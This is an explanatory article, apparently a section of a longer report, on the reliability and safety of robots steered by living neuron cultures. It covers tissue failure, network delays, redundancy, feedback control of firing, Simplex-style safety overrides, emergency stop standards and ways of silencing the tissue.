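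Raising the current could compensate for a while, but strong stimulation can do damage. Engineers usually give each pulse two opposite phases, so that the second takes back the charge the first delivers. At 4 microamps, a 100-microsecond phase delivers 0.4 nanocoulombs. If the phases don't match, charge builds up and can drive chemical reactions that corrode the electrode or harm the cells. A software controller has no real equivalent, because sensor readings don't normally wear out the computer that processes them.

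Cells can also come loose from the electrodes, for example if medium flows too fast. Doherty and colleagues adjust the flow partly to prevent this. A detached culture may look exactly like a dead one in the electrical recording, but a camera can often show the difference. Partial detachment is harder to deal with. If the electrodes used for "turn left" lose contact with the cells, the robot may drive forward and turn right normally but never turn left.

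Carrying the tissue on the robot would make many of these faults more likely. Jolts could shift an organoid, form bubbles, or shake the cables and add electrical noise. The severity of these effects is unknown, because the neurons controlling machines such as Potter's robot stayed in the laboratory. Organoids do seem to tolerate gentle handling. In *A feedback-driven brain organoid platform enables automated maintenance*, Voitiuk, Seiler and colleagues saw no immediate effect on firing rates during a week-long test of automated feeding.

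### Lost connections, late commands and tampering

If the tissue stays in a laboratory, the robot depends on the network instead. The Cortical Cloud that Schottlender and colleagues used gives remote users real-time access to CL1 units in Melbourne. Light in optical fibre travels roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal from a robot in London, about 17,000 kilometres away, would take at least 170 milliseconds to make the round trip. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel 8.5 centimetres in that time, and further while the neurons responded.

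Losing the connection is a problem for any robot that depends on a remote computer, whether or not its controller is alive. If the connection drops, the neurons are unharmed but the robot receives no commands. The software must not treat a missing message as a count of zero spikes. In the Doom demonstration, the training computer and the CL1 exchanged messages through UDP, a network protocol that does not resend lost ones. A lost message there interrupts a game character for a moment, but a physical robot needs a safe state to fall back on.

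Timing faults also have close equivalents in ordinary real-time software. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) describes the programming interface for the CL1, which guarantees the order of pulses on each electrode and accepts or rejects a planned sequence as a whole. It explicitly does not guarantee "deterministic biological responses". According to Cortical Labs' documentation, a control program that falls behind schedule stops with a timeout error by default, but the company's simulator does not raise this error. A robot program could therefore pass every test in the simulator and then halt on the real device.

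Remote access also allows tampering. FinalSpark's users can operate pumps, cameras and stimulation over the internet, along with an ultraviolet light that releases chemicals such as dopamine from an inactive form. An intruder with this access could send a robot false commands, as with any networked machine, but could also starve the tissue or alter its responses by stimulating it.

A living controller is harder to restore after an attack than a software one. The owner of a hacked software controller can restore a trusted copy, but a culture has no such copy, and its ordinary drift could hide a small change made by an intruder. With a protected log of every pulse, the owner could at least detect unauthorized stimulation. Remote users also need to be prevented from changing the limits on current and pump settings. FinalSpark's stimulation hardware can produce 2.5 milliamps, 125 times the top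 of the normal range that Jordan and colleagues list.

The same difficulty can arise without an attack. If one research group stimulates an organoid for a week and another then uses it to steer a robot, the second group inherits any changes the first group's pulses made to the organoid's connections.

### Would three organoids be safer than one?

Engineers often protect a machine against failures by duplicating its critical parts. A Braille study by Liu and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2026 and covered by New Atlas, seems to support doing this with tissue. A robotic arm, which the organoids did not control, slid a touch sensor over 26 Braille letters, and an encoder converted each recording into pulses on eight electrodes. A conventional classifier then identified the letter from the organoids' spike counts. It was right 61% of the time on average with one organoid and 83%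 with three.

With three organoids, the classifier received 24 spike counts instead of eight, and the organoids' responses differed enough for the extra counts to be useful. But the same type of classifier reached 82% when Liu and colleagues gave it the stimulation settings directly, without an organoid. The spike counts from three organoids therefore contained about as much information as the encoder had already put into the pulses.

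In one test, Liu and colleagues also corrupted the data by setting 40% of the readings from half the electrodes on each organoid to zero, which lowered the accuracy with three organoids from 83% to 72%. Without organoids, similar corruption of the stimulation settings lowered accuracy from 82% to 59%, though the comparison is loose because the missing numbers were of different kinds. The organoid test removed a fifth of the spike counts, scattered across all three organoids, whereas the death of one organoid would permanently remove a third of them at once. Liu and colleagues leave removing whole organoids to future work.

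The three organoids also shared an array, an incubator and the medium beneath them, so an infection or a failed heater could disable all three. Routine maintenance would also disable them all, because FinalSpark replaces all the organoids on an array together, which takes about an hour.

A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each organoid has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, about what an average life of 100 days implies. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same day is 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose that a fraction β of failures have a shared cause that disables all three. With *p* as the daily chance of failure, the chance of losing everything in one day is roughly

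*P* ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)³

If only one failure in ten is shared, β is 0.1 and *P* is about 0.001. The three organoids are then a thousand times more likely to fail together than in the simple calculation, and adding a fourth would barely help. Nobody has measured β for organoids on one array, but they share heating, air and medium, so it could easily be higher than 0.1.

The way the software combines the organoids' responses also matters. If three organoids each detect an obstacle 90% of the time, independently of each other, a robot that turns when at least two respond will turn for about 97% of obstacles. If one organoid dies and the software keeps counting its lack of response as "no obstacle", both remaining organoids have to respond, and the figure falls to 81%, which is worse than the 90% a single healthy organoid would give. Redundancy therefore helps only if the software can recognise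 dead tissue and change the rule, for example by turning when either remaining organoid responds, though this would also cause more false alarms.

Separate incubators, pumps, power supplies and batches of medium would reduce the shared failures, but each adds cost and maintenance. The tissue would ideally also come from different batches of cells, since cultures from one batch develop alike and may age alike. For a task such as avoiding walls, a simple software controller is a cheaper backup. Infection, evaporation and a lack of oxygen can't affect it, but it can still share a power supply or a faulty sensor with the neurons.

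## How can the neurons and the robot be kept within limits?

A software backup protects a robot only if it takes over before the robot hits something. Some limits, such as a top speed, should apply even while the neurons are working normally. Engineers can limit the tissue by stimulating it to keep its activity in a chosen range, or limit the robot by restricting what it does with the tissue's output. Laboratories have held simple measures of tissue activity steady for hours, mostly in dishes with no robot attached. Restricting robots is an established branch of engineering, and most of its methods work the same whether or not the controller is alive.

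### Two neurons and one electrode

A linear system whose next state is *x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* is controllable, in the strict sense, if the matrix [*B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has *n* linearly independent columns, where *n* is the number of variables in the state.

An example with two neurons shows how little this can mean in practice. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be their activity above or below its usual level, and suppose that half of any difference from that level persists into the next step. Neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength *w*, and the only electrode reaches neuron 1. With semicolons between the rows,

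*A* = (0.5, 0; *w*, 0.5),  *B* = (1; 0),  *AB* = (0.5; *w*)

*B* and *AB* point in different directions unless *w* is zero, so the pair is controllable if the synapse has any effect. Suppose an experimenter wants to bring neuron 1 to 0 and neuron 2 to 1. Starting from rest, two successive inputs *u*₀ and *u*₁ give *x*₁ = 0.5*u*₀ + *u*₁ and *x*₂ = *wu*₀. If *w* is 0.5, the experimenter needs an input of 2 followed by one of −1.

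If *w* is 0.01, the pair is still controllable, but the inputs become 100 and −50. The test doesn't measure how strong the inputs have to be, but real stimulators have a maximum output and strong pulses can damage cells. The negative input is also a problem, because an electrical pulse mostly makes neurons fire and there may be no pulse that does the opposite.

Reaching a state is also easier than staying there. One step after neuron 2 reaches 1, it falls back to 0.5 whatever the experimenter does, because an input takes an extra step to reach neuron 2. With *w* at 0.5, neuron 2 can stay at 1 only if neuron 1 does too, so the experimenter can't hold neuron 2 at 1 on its own, even though the system is controllable.

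The pair fails the test if the electrode excites both neurons equally and they have no synapse between them. *B* is then (1; 1) and *AB* is (0.5; 0.5), which points in the same direction, so no sequence of pulses can make the two neurons differ. This matters because electrodes in a real dish excite many cells at once. Zhou and colleagues seeded up to 200,000 neurons on each 60-electrode array, or more than 3,000 per electrode. The review *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays* describes a chip with 1,024 electrodes that can each record and stimulate, but with the same number of neurons, that chip would still have about 200 per electrode.

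Even with an electrode for every cell, an engineer would need to know *A*, which for 200,000 neurons has 40 billion entries that plasticity keeps changing. Neurons also fire only above a threshold, so halving a pulse does not halve the response. In practice, the electrodes miss most of the activity, so nobody could check whether the culture had reached the chosen state. Researchers have therefore tried to control only a few overall features of the activity.

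### Stopping network bursts

Bursts are an obvious target because they can trigger false commands and weaken the response to the next stimulus. In *Controlling Bursting in Cortical Cultures with Closed-loop Multi-electrode Stimulation*, Wagenaar, Madhavan and colleagues (2005) suspected that cultures keep bursting because they lack the steady input a brain region receives from its neighbours. They replaced that input with electrical pulses in five-minute runs.

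The effect depended heavily on the pattern of the pulses. Slow pulses to a single electrode set off bursts and so made the cultures burstier. Faster pulses to one electrode suppressed bursts at first, but the nearby neurons responded less and less, and the bursts came back after about a minute. The group then spread the pulses over more electrodes, so that the culture received many pulses but each electrode received few. At 50 pulses a second over 25 electrodes, or two a second at each, the bursts stopped completely.

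Feedback reduces the number of electrodes needed to control bursting. In *Control of Bursting in Neuronal Ensembles* (Wagenaar, Pine and Potter, 2004), software delivered ten pulses a second over ten electrodes and kept adjusting the voltage until the culture fired at a preset rate. At about 500 spikes a second, counted over 55 electrodes, the bursts disappeared in just over half of the cultures. This is useful for research, but a robot's owner would want to know beforehand whether the method would work on a particular culture.

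Bursting resumed within seconds when the pulses stopped, so if the stimulator failed while the robot was driving, the bursts would return. Lasting changes are harder to produce. In his doctoral thesis, *Development and Control of Epileptiform Bursting in Dissociated Cortical Cultures* (2006), Wagenaar tried several kinds of strong stimulation meant to alter a culture's connections. None changed the culture's bursts or responses more than they changed on their own.

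Background pulses would also require redesigning some decoders. Warwick's wall-avoiding robot, which sometimes turned unprompted, needed only one spike on one electrode to turn. Suppressing bursts with background pulses would not fix this, because 500 spikes a second over 55 electrodes is about nine per electrode, so the robot would receive a command to turn about nine times a second. Its decoder would have to detect responses that stood out from the new background.

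### Holding the firing rate steady

The most precise control of a whole culture so far uses light. Newman, Fong and colleagues (2015), in *Optogenetic feedback control of neural activity*, gave rat neurons genes for light-sensitive proteins, so that blue light made them fire and yellow light quietened them. Their software measured the average firing rate, subtracted it from a target to get the error *e*, and set the light with a standard rule called proportional-integral control:

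*u*(*t*) = *K* [*e*(*t*) + (1/*T*) ∫ *e* d*t*]

The first term responds to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so the light keeps getting stronger if the culture stays below its target. *K* sets how strongly the software reacts, and *T* sets how much weight past errors carry.

Newman and colleagues tried to hold each of seven cultures at eleven target firing rates, from 0 to 10 spikes a second per detected neuron, for a minute at a time. They succeeded in 71 of the 77 trials, and the rate settled in about eight seconds on average. With a simpler rule that switched the light on and off, they held one culture at six of seven targets for 12 hours each. At the highest target, 6 spikes a second, the stimulator reached its maximum after about seven hours and the firing rate fell. They also kept cultures at their normal rate for 24 hours while drugs blocked some of the neurons' excitatory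 signals.

They then recorded the light from successful trials and played it back to the same cultures without feedback. The firing rates became erratic. A stimulus that worked at one moment didn't work later, even in the same dish, so nobody can rely on a schedule of pulses worked out in advance.

Feedback can also fail. When *K* was above about 1, ten times its normal value, the software overcorrected and the firing rate swung widely. Control also largely failed in a culture in which the group had blocked inhibitory signals with a drug, a common way to imitate epilepsy, and the proportional-integral rule reached only two of the targets. The on-off rule, with a different light-sensitive protein, held another such culture at its normal rate for three hours, but a burst tended to follow whenever the light went off, and the software had to cut the burst short. A method tuned on healthy tissue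 may therefore fail during seizure-like firing, when a robot would most need it.

Neurons can fire more or less in step with one another even when their average firing rate is held steady. By changing only the shape of the light signal, Newman and colleagues made neurons fire up to 41% more in step, or 18% less, while holding the average at the same target. A decoder that compares different parts of the dish could therefore produce different commands at the same average rate.

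Holding the average firing rate steady also conflicts with any decoder that reads that average. The graphene robot turns when its organoids' firing rate doubles, so a perfect rate controller would prevent it from turning and it would walk into every obstacle. The controller and decoder can work together if the decoder instead steers by something else, such as the difference between the firing rates of two regions, *r*₁ − *r*₂. If feedback holds the sum *r*₁ + *r*₂ at 10 spikes a second, the difference can't exceed 10 in either direction, because neither rate can be negative. This limits how sharply the robot can turn. But if the feedback takes eight seconds to settle, it will be too slow to enforce that limit during a burst that lasts less than a second.

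### Building a more orderly network

Another approach is to grow tissue that is easier to control. Maurer, Vasiliauskaitė and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop optimisation of spatiotemporal stimulation in patterned neuronal networks*, used tiny channels to guide how neurons connect, instead of letting them wire themselves at random. The networks' responses to different pulse patterns stayed stable and distinguishable over hours of continuous operation. For some pairs of patterns, the response to one still depended on which pattern came before it.

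The group then had learning programs search for stimulation patterns that made activity travel clockwise around the network for as long as possible. All the programs did better than random stimulation. A person would have had trouble guessing the best patterns, because they did not simply copy the clockwise sequence. Some programs could also take the previous stimulus into account, which helped with particular pairs but not overall.

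These networks were not connected to a robot, and they stayed stable for only a few hours, which is shorter than a working day with recharging breaks. Stable responses would still help with a basic problem for any neuron-driven robot, which is that the decoder's settings go out of date. However, an engineered network can behave in fewer ways. If living tissue is attractive mainly because it reorganises itself, a layout that prevents much of this also removes some of the reason for using it.

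### Limits on what the robot will do

Outside the tissue, the simplest limit is a short list of commands, each with a built-in end. "Forward 20 centimetres, then stop" is safer than "forward" because the robot stops even if no further command arrives. The motor electronics can also cap speed and force, whatever the decoder's output. If a surge in dying tissue would drive a robot at 1 metre per second for 30 seconds, a cap of 0.3 metres per second would cut the distance from 30 metres to 9. It would also cut the energy of an impact by a factor of 11, since energy rises with the square of speed. Other limits are still needed because 9 metres is a long way for the robot to travel uncontrolled.

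One of these is a timeout, which stops the robot when commands or spikes stop arriving. Missing commands are easy to handle. If the tissue's computer sends ten commands a second, the robot can stop after three in a row are missing, having covered 15 centimetres at half a metre per second. A lack of spikes is harder to interpret because healthy neurons are sometimes quiet. Suppose a culture produces ten spikes a second in total, at random. The chance that a given spike is followed by a gap of more than one second is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, and there are 36,000 spikes in an hour. A one-second timeout would therefore cause between one and two false stops an hour. A two-second timeout would cause fewer than one a year, but the robot could travel a metre before it stopped. Real spikes cluster in bursts with long silences between them, so the timeout would have to be even longer and set separately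 for each culture.

Software can also check for too many spikes. *BiœmuS*, a system that connects organoids to electronic model neurons, detects network bursts in an organoid by adding up its activity over a sliding window of 250 milliseconds. A robot could ignore the decoder during a burst and stop if bursts became unusually frequent. The robot might move another 12 centimetres or so before the software recognised the burst. This check would catch the surge from dying tissue, but it would miss a culture whose responses had drifted, because such a culture fires at a normal rate even though the resulting commands are wrong.

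### An override that ignores the tissue

No check on spikes can guarantee a good command, so engineers who work with untrusted controllers usually check the command's consequences instead. Their standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers try out complex new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts: the controller nobody can fully trust, a simple safety controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. With living neurons as the untrusted controller, one cycle would go like this:

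1. The decoder turns the latest spikes into a command.
2. The monitor reads the robot's speed and surroundings from sensors connected to it directly, without going through the tissue.
3. It calculates where the robot could be by the next check if the command went ahead.
4. If the safety controller could still bring the robot to a safe stop from all of those places, the command goes to the motors.
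5. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.

For a robot driving towards a wall, step 4 comes down to one inequality. Let *v* be the speed, *T* the time between checks, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a margin for sensor error. The monitor allows the robot to continue if the distance to the wall is at least

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*

For a robot moving at half a metre per second, with a check every tenth of a second and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 22.5 centimetres, including a 5-centimetre margin. This distance is the same whether the neurons are well trained, drifting or dying, because the monitor allows for a possible full-speed command at any moment.

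The safety controller still has to be right. Engineers traditionally prove this in advance, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced the proof with a check while the machine is running. Before the robot carries out a new command, the software works out a plan for stopping from wherever the command would leave the robot, and simulates that plan. If the plan is safe, the command goes ahead and the software stores the plan. If not, the robot carries out the last plan stored. As long as the first plan is safe, the robot always has a safe one available. Mehmood and colleagues proved that their design is safe and used it to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method needs no information about the inside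 of either controller, so it is well suited to living neurons.

A *safety filter* is a gentler alternative that changes an unsafe command as little as possible. For the same robot, the filter could cap the speed at 0.5(*d* − 0.3) metres per second, where *d* is the distance to the wall in metres. If the neurons command half a metre per second, the robot moves at that speed until it is 1.3 metres from the wall. It then slows down, to 0.35 metres per second at 1 metre and 0.1 at half a metre, and would come to rest 30 centimetres away. The neurons can still choose the direction throughout.

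### What the override takes for granted

These guarantees depend on the monitor having accurate information about the robot and its surroundings. On a slippery floor, the brakes might slow the robot at only a quarter of the assumed rate. The robot would then need 60 centimetres to stop safely, but the monitor would intervene only 22.5 centimetres from the wall, and the robot would hit it at about 0.4 metres per second. If the sensors miss a glass door, the monitor will let the robot drive into it. A software-controlled robot with the same override would have the same accidents.

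A robot needs more room around moving people. The robot in the example takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly a metre in that time, so the safe distance grows from 22.5 centimetres to about 1.2 metres. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) deals with this by calculating every position that a vehicle and its neighbours could reach within a short time. If their possible positions overlap, the safety controller takes over. This works well only if the assumed top speed of the neighbours is realistic, because the robot will stop constantly if it is too high and fail to account for someone running if it is too low.

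The monitor also has to keep working when other parts fail. *S3A* (2012) describes a monitor and safety controller that run on their own chip, so they keep working if the computer running the complex controller crashes. The monitor watches the state of that computer as well as the physical machine to detect intruders. With a living controller, the monitor could also watch the life support. If the temperature or flow of nutrients left its normal range, the safety controller could take over before the neurons' firing changed.

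There is less agreement about when to return control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the traditional design, in which the safety controller keeps control permanently once it has taken over. Under that design, the neurons in Warwick's robot would lose control permanently the first time they missed a wall. Phan and colleagues instead allow control to switch back, and they retrain the neural network to make unsafe commands rarer. One of their examples is a wheeled rover crossing a field of obstacles. With living neurons, it may be reasonable to return control after a missed wall, but after a life-support alarm someone would need to test the tissue first.

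Simplex has a good record elsewhere. *S3A* lists remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics among its earlier uses, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on it for learned controllers that are too complex to verify completely. Nobody appears to have published a test of Simplex on a robot driven by living neurons, so its suitability here is an inference. That inference is fairly safe for collisions, because the argument for Simplex does not depend on what kind of controller issues the command.

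### One decision every six to twelve seconds

Another reason to keep collision avoidance out of the tissue is that the tissue makes decisions slowly. The best settings in the grid-world study used four ticks per decision at one or two ticks per second, which allowed one move every 6 to 12 seconds, including feedback. A robot that kept moving at an assumed 0.5 metres per second would travel 3 to 6 metres between decisions, which could be enough to cross a living room.

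Turning off the feedback would shorten the gap to between 2 and 4 seconds, or 1 to 2 metres, which is still too far. Much faster decisions would be difficult because the encoder represents a smell by how fast it sends pulses. At its slowest setting of four pulses a second, the culture needs a quarter of a second to receive even two pulses. An electronic monitor that checks ten times a second lets the robot move 5 centimetres between checks.

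Other living controllers, such as Potter's and the Doom system, are much faster. The reason to give them an electronic override is reliability rather than speed, because a fast controller can still fail to avoid a wall, as Warwick's often did.

A robot could also move 20 centimetres after each decision and then stand still until its neurons made the next one, so that it never travelled farther than that on a single command. With the grid-world timing, it would average between 1.7 and 3.3 centimetres per second, which is acceptable in a laboratory but very slow for deliveries.

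### How much is left for the neurons to decide?

Every limit takes some decisions away from the tissue. Suppose the robot is in a square pen 2 metres wide, and the override takes control whenever it is too close to a wall. With a margin of 22.5 centimetres, the neurons steer on 60% of the floor. With the 60 centimetres needed on a slippery surface, they steer on 16%, and with the 1.2 metres needed around people, they never steer. A better override would return control as soon as the robot faced away from the wall, and a filter would only slow the robot, but with either one, a wider margin would still leave the neurons with less control.

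Short lists of commands have a similar effect. A choice between three actions contains at most about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3). At one choice every 6 to 12 seconds, even a culture that always chose correctly would contribute at most 0.13 to 0.26 bits per second to the robot's behaviour.

Some proposed designs give the neurons less control. *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence* describes a hypothetical mobile robot exploring an unfamiliar place. Its neurons turn signals from touch, distance and motion sensors into patterns that reflect events such as a slipping wheel. Conventional AI then reads those patterns, keeps a map, enforces limits on collisions and energy, and selects the next movement. This would be much safer than letting the neurons drive, but they would be closer to a sensor than to a controller.

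The override also makes the neurons' performance harder to judge. A robot with a good safety controller would avoid walls even if random numbers replaced the spikes, so experimenters would learn almost nothing about the tissue from a thousand trials without a collision. They would need to report how often the override stepped in and compare that with the rate for random commands in the same pen. If the two rates were equal, the neurons would contribute nothing to safety. They might still be useful for something the override doesn't control, such as choosing which part of a building to explore.

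The safety controller can also interfere with training. If the software rewards the culture whenever the robot avoids a wall, it will also reward turns that the controller made, and the pulses may strengthen whatever the neurons happened to be doing at the time. The software should therefore withhold feedback for any movement the neurons didn't command. But if the override always corrects the culture's mistakes, the culture never receives the signal that follows a collision and can't learn from it. Experimenters could count each intervention as a mistake and deliver the corresponding feedback, which would let the culture learn from near-collisions. Whether cultures would learn to need the override less often is an open question.

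## How is the robot switched off, and can it be started again?

Switching off an ordinary robot usually takes one action, because cutting power to its computer also stops the program. Switching off a robot controlled by living neurons can mean four different actions, and doing one does not do the others.

| Act | How people do it | How fast it works | Can they undo it? | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
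| Stop the motors | Cut their power or apply the brakes | Usually under a second in a small robot | Yes, at once | A legged or flying robot may fall |
| Cut the link | Block the tissue's commands and the pulses it receives | Well under a second | Yes, but the tissue changes meanwhile | The robot may continue its last command |
| Silence the tissue | Drugs, cooling or light | Thousandths of a second to about 20 minutes | Usually, if the silence is short | Firing may rise first, and long silence can rewire the network |
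| End its life | Withdraw life support or add disinfectant | Minutes to days | No | Tissue that seems dead may fire again |

The safest order is to switch off the motors, then cut the link, and only then interfere with the tissue. Some ways of silencing neurons make them fire more at first, and dying tissue occasionally produces a surge of activity.

### Stopping the motors

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes them for robot arms:

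- **Category 0:** the robot loses power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the robot comes to a controlled stop and then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the robot comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

A Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, may not be the fastest, because a motor without power does not necessarily brake. A wheeled robot moving at half a metre per second travels another 1.25 metres if it coasts to a halt at 0.1 metres per second squared, but only 12.5 centimetres if it brakes actively at 1 metre per second squared. Designers can cut the power immediately and still brake the robot by using brakes that a spring closes and electricity holds open, because these engage as soon as the power goes.

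An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. The choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine. The stop must also override every other function in every operating mode. A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers the design of emergency stops.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation has similar rules. The emergency stop must work at all times and stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device, which must allow a restart without causing one. This last rule is especially useful with a living controller, because the neurons keep firing during the stop. If releasing the button reconnected the motors straight away, the robot would act on whatever spikes came next.

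A category 2 stop suits a short pause. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes how a robot can hold still under power while a worker is nearby and resume automatically once the area is clear. This saves time, and it makes sense for a program that is in the same condition after the pause as before it. It is reasonable to assume this of neurons for a few seconds at most, since even one network burst can weaken the next response.

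A hard-wired stop is a switch in the circuit that supplies the motors. In simplified form, the force from a motor is

*F* = *sky*

where *y* is the decoder's command, *k* is a constant that depends on the motor, and *s* is 1 when the switch is closed and 0 when it is open. The neurons can change only *y*. When *s* is 0, the force is 0 for every possible *y*, so the stop works whether the tissue is healthy, bursting or dying.

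Engineers can test this switch without any neurons present by sending the motors a full-speed command and then opening the circuit. The result remains valid when the tissue's behavior drifts or the tissue is replaced, because neither changes the circuit. Most other tests of a neuron-driven robot are no longer valid once its tissue changes.

Such a switch can still fail if its contacts weld together or a wireless button loses its signal. A wireless system should stop the robot when the signal is lost. A software-controlled robot has the same problems and remedies. Sending the stop command through the tissue would be much less reliable. In the typical run Warwick's group described, the culture responded to about two-thirds of the pulses sent to it, so a stop button that depended on it would have failed about one time in three.

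### Robots that fall over without power

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting the power to a walking humanoid's motors will make it fall, which could do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, including those with two or four legs.

Such a robot needs a safe state that it can reach under control. A robot dog could stop walking, lower its body to the floor and only then cut the power to its legs, which is a category 1 stop. The program that lowers the body must work without commands from the neurons. That should be easy to arrange in a robot like the Cortical Labs robot dog, if its neurons only choose where it goes.

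A category 0 stop is even less suitable for a flying robot. If its motors were cut off at a height of 5 metres, it would fall for about a second and hit the ground at roughly 10 metres per second. It should land under the control of ordinary software, or release a parachute if the motors have failed. The living controllers described so far have flown only simulated aircraft, and the draft ISO standard excludes airborne robots.

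### Cutting the link in both directions

One half of the link between the tissue and the robot carries commands from the decoder to the motors, and the other half carries sensor readings through the encoder to the tissue. Cutting only one half can have odd results.

If someone disconnects the sensors but leaves the commands connected, the robot can still move. Warwick's robot made 16 unprompted turns in 140 seconds in a typical run, and spontaneous activity would keep causing such turns with the sonar unplugged. If someone disconnects the commands instead, the robot stands still while its sensors continue to stimulate the tissue. If a robot like the graphene one were parked in front of a wall for eight hours, at one flash a second, its organoids would receive 28,800 flashes and might learn to ignore the signal.

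Software can cut both halves within milliseconds. Some motor controllers keep running at the last speed they received, so the software must also set what the motors do next. The timeout described earlier does this by stopping the robot after a few missing commands. Under the European Union's regulation, neither losing nor regaining a connection may create a hazard, so a robot must not start driving when its network connection returns.

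On a robot that carries its own tissue, the emergency stop should cut power to the motors but not to the pumps and heater. Otherwise every press of the button would endanger the neurons, and an operator who knew this might hesitate to press it. A software controller doesn't have this problem as long as there is a saved copy.

### Why neurons keep firing without electricity

Neurons get their energy mainly from glucose and oxygen in their medium, not from the power supply that feeds the electrodes. They use the glucose and oxygen to make ATP, which powers molecular pumps that keep more potassium inside the cell membrane and more sodium outside. This difference stores energy, as a charged battery does. A spike uses a little of that energy when sodium flows in and potassium flows out, and the pumps then restore the difference.

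Unplugging the electrode array prevents the computer from detecting or provoking spikes, but the neurons continue to fire spontaneously. Turning off life support eventually stops them. How long this takes depends on what they lose and how completely. Electrical activity in rat brains stops within about a minute when the oxygen supply fails completely, but it can last far longer when the loss is partial. Voogd, Thijs and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothermia improves neuronal network recovery in a human-derived in vitro model*, lowered the oxygen around human neurons from 20% to 2%. Firing declined gradually and took up to 42 hours to stop.

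Withdrawing oxygen is also a damaging way to silence tissue. Voogd and colleagues restored it after 48 hours and measured the cultures again six hours later. The firing rate was 54% of its original level, and the rate of network bursts was 29%. Cultures kept at 39 °C during the shortage fared worse, although they fired more than the others for the first 14 hours. A robot whose incubator lost oxygen and overheated could therefore be more active for most of a day than one whose incubator only lost oxygen.

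### Silencing the tissue without killing it

Several methods can quieten neurons more gently. The times below come from different kinds of tissue, so they are only roughly comparable. Those marked as estimates are inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Time to take effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking spikes with tetrodotoxin | Up to 20 minutes | About half an hour of washing, sometimes longer |
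| Blocking synapses with CNQX | Minutes (estimate) | Complete after washing |
| Anaesthetic gas | Minutes (estimate) | Minutes to hours (estimate) |
| Cooling | Minutes, depending on the equipment (estimate) | On rewarming, if the tissue is unharmed |
| Light | Thousandths of a second (estimate) | When the light goes off |
| Low oxygen | Up to 42 hours | Partial |

Tetrodotoxin (TTX), the poison found in pufferfish, blocks the sodium channels that most neurons need to fire. In *Microfluidic Bi-Layer Platform to Study Functional Interaction between Co-Cultured Neural Networks*, researchers grew two connected networks in separate chambers and added TTX to one of them. Firing in that chamber fell to zero within 20 minutes, while the firing rate in the other did not change for three hours. An operator might therefore be able to silence one part of a living controller and leave another working.

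The dose of TTX has to be high enough. Wrosch, von Einem and colleagues (2017), in *Rewiring of neuronal networks during synaptic silencing*, found that at 0.5 micromoles per litre, rat neurons gave less than 1% of their normal response to electrical stimulation. At 0.1 micromoles per litre, the human neurons in *An Electrophysiological and Pharmacological Study of the Properties of Human iPSC-Derived Neurons* still produced 40 spikes, compared with 163 before. A single spike was enough to turn Warwick's robot, so tissue given the lower dose could still move it.

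Someone has to wash the drug out. *A transcription-dependent increase in miniature EPSC frequency accompanies late-phase plasticity* describes changing the medium three times at ten-minute intervals, then giving the networks another ten minutes to recover.

How well the cultures recover depends on how long they were silent. The rat cultures in *The Association between Hypoxia-Induced Low Activity and Apoptosis* regained their full firing rate after three or six hours of TTX. But for four of the six cultures in the six-hour group, that result comes from recordings made a day after the washout, so recovery may not have been immediate. After 12 hours of silence, the firing rate also recovered, but about 30% fewer electrodes detected activity. After 24 hours, the firing rate did not recover, and many cells were dying.

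Some cultures can be silenced for longer than twelve hours. Wrosch and colleagues silenced cultures from another part of the rat brain, the hippocampus, for up to six days and found no loss of viability. The difference may come from the brain region or from how the laboratories prepared the cells. An operator would have to find the limit for each type of tissue before relying on TTX overnight.

Drugs that block synapses stop neurons from exciting one another, but may not stop them from firing. In *The Influence of Cold Temperature on Cellular Excitability of Hippocampal Networks*, de la Peña, Mälkiä and colleagues (2012) found that one such drug, CNQX, abolished excitatory synaptic currents in mouse cultures, and that the currents returned fully after they washed the drug out. When they used a mixture of blockers and cooled the cells, 5 of 25 neurons still fired.

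Anaesthetics may excite neural tissue before they suppress it. Becker, Eder and colleagues (2012), in *Low Dose Isoflurane Exerts Opposing Effects on Neuronal Network Excitability*, tested the anaesthetic isoflurane on slices of rat brain. At about 0.1 millimoles per litre, it made the hippocampus more excitable and the neocortex less so. Above 0.3 millimoles per litre, it suppressed both. The concentration passes through the lower range as it rises and again as the drug clears, so a controller made of hippocampal tissue might become more active during both shutdown and restart.

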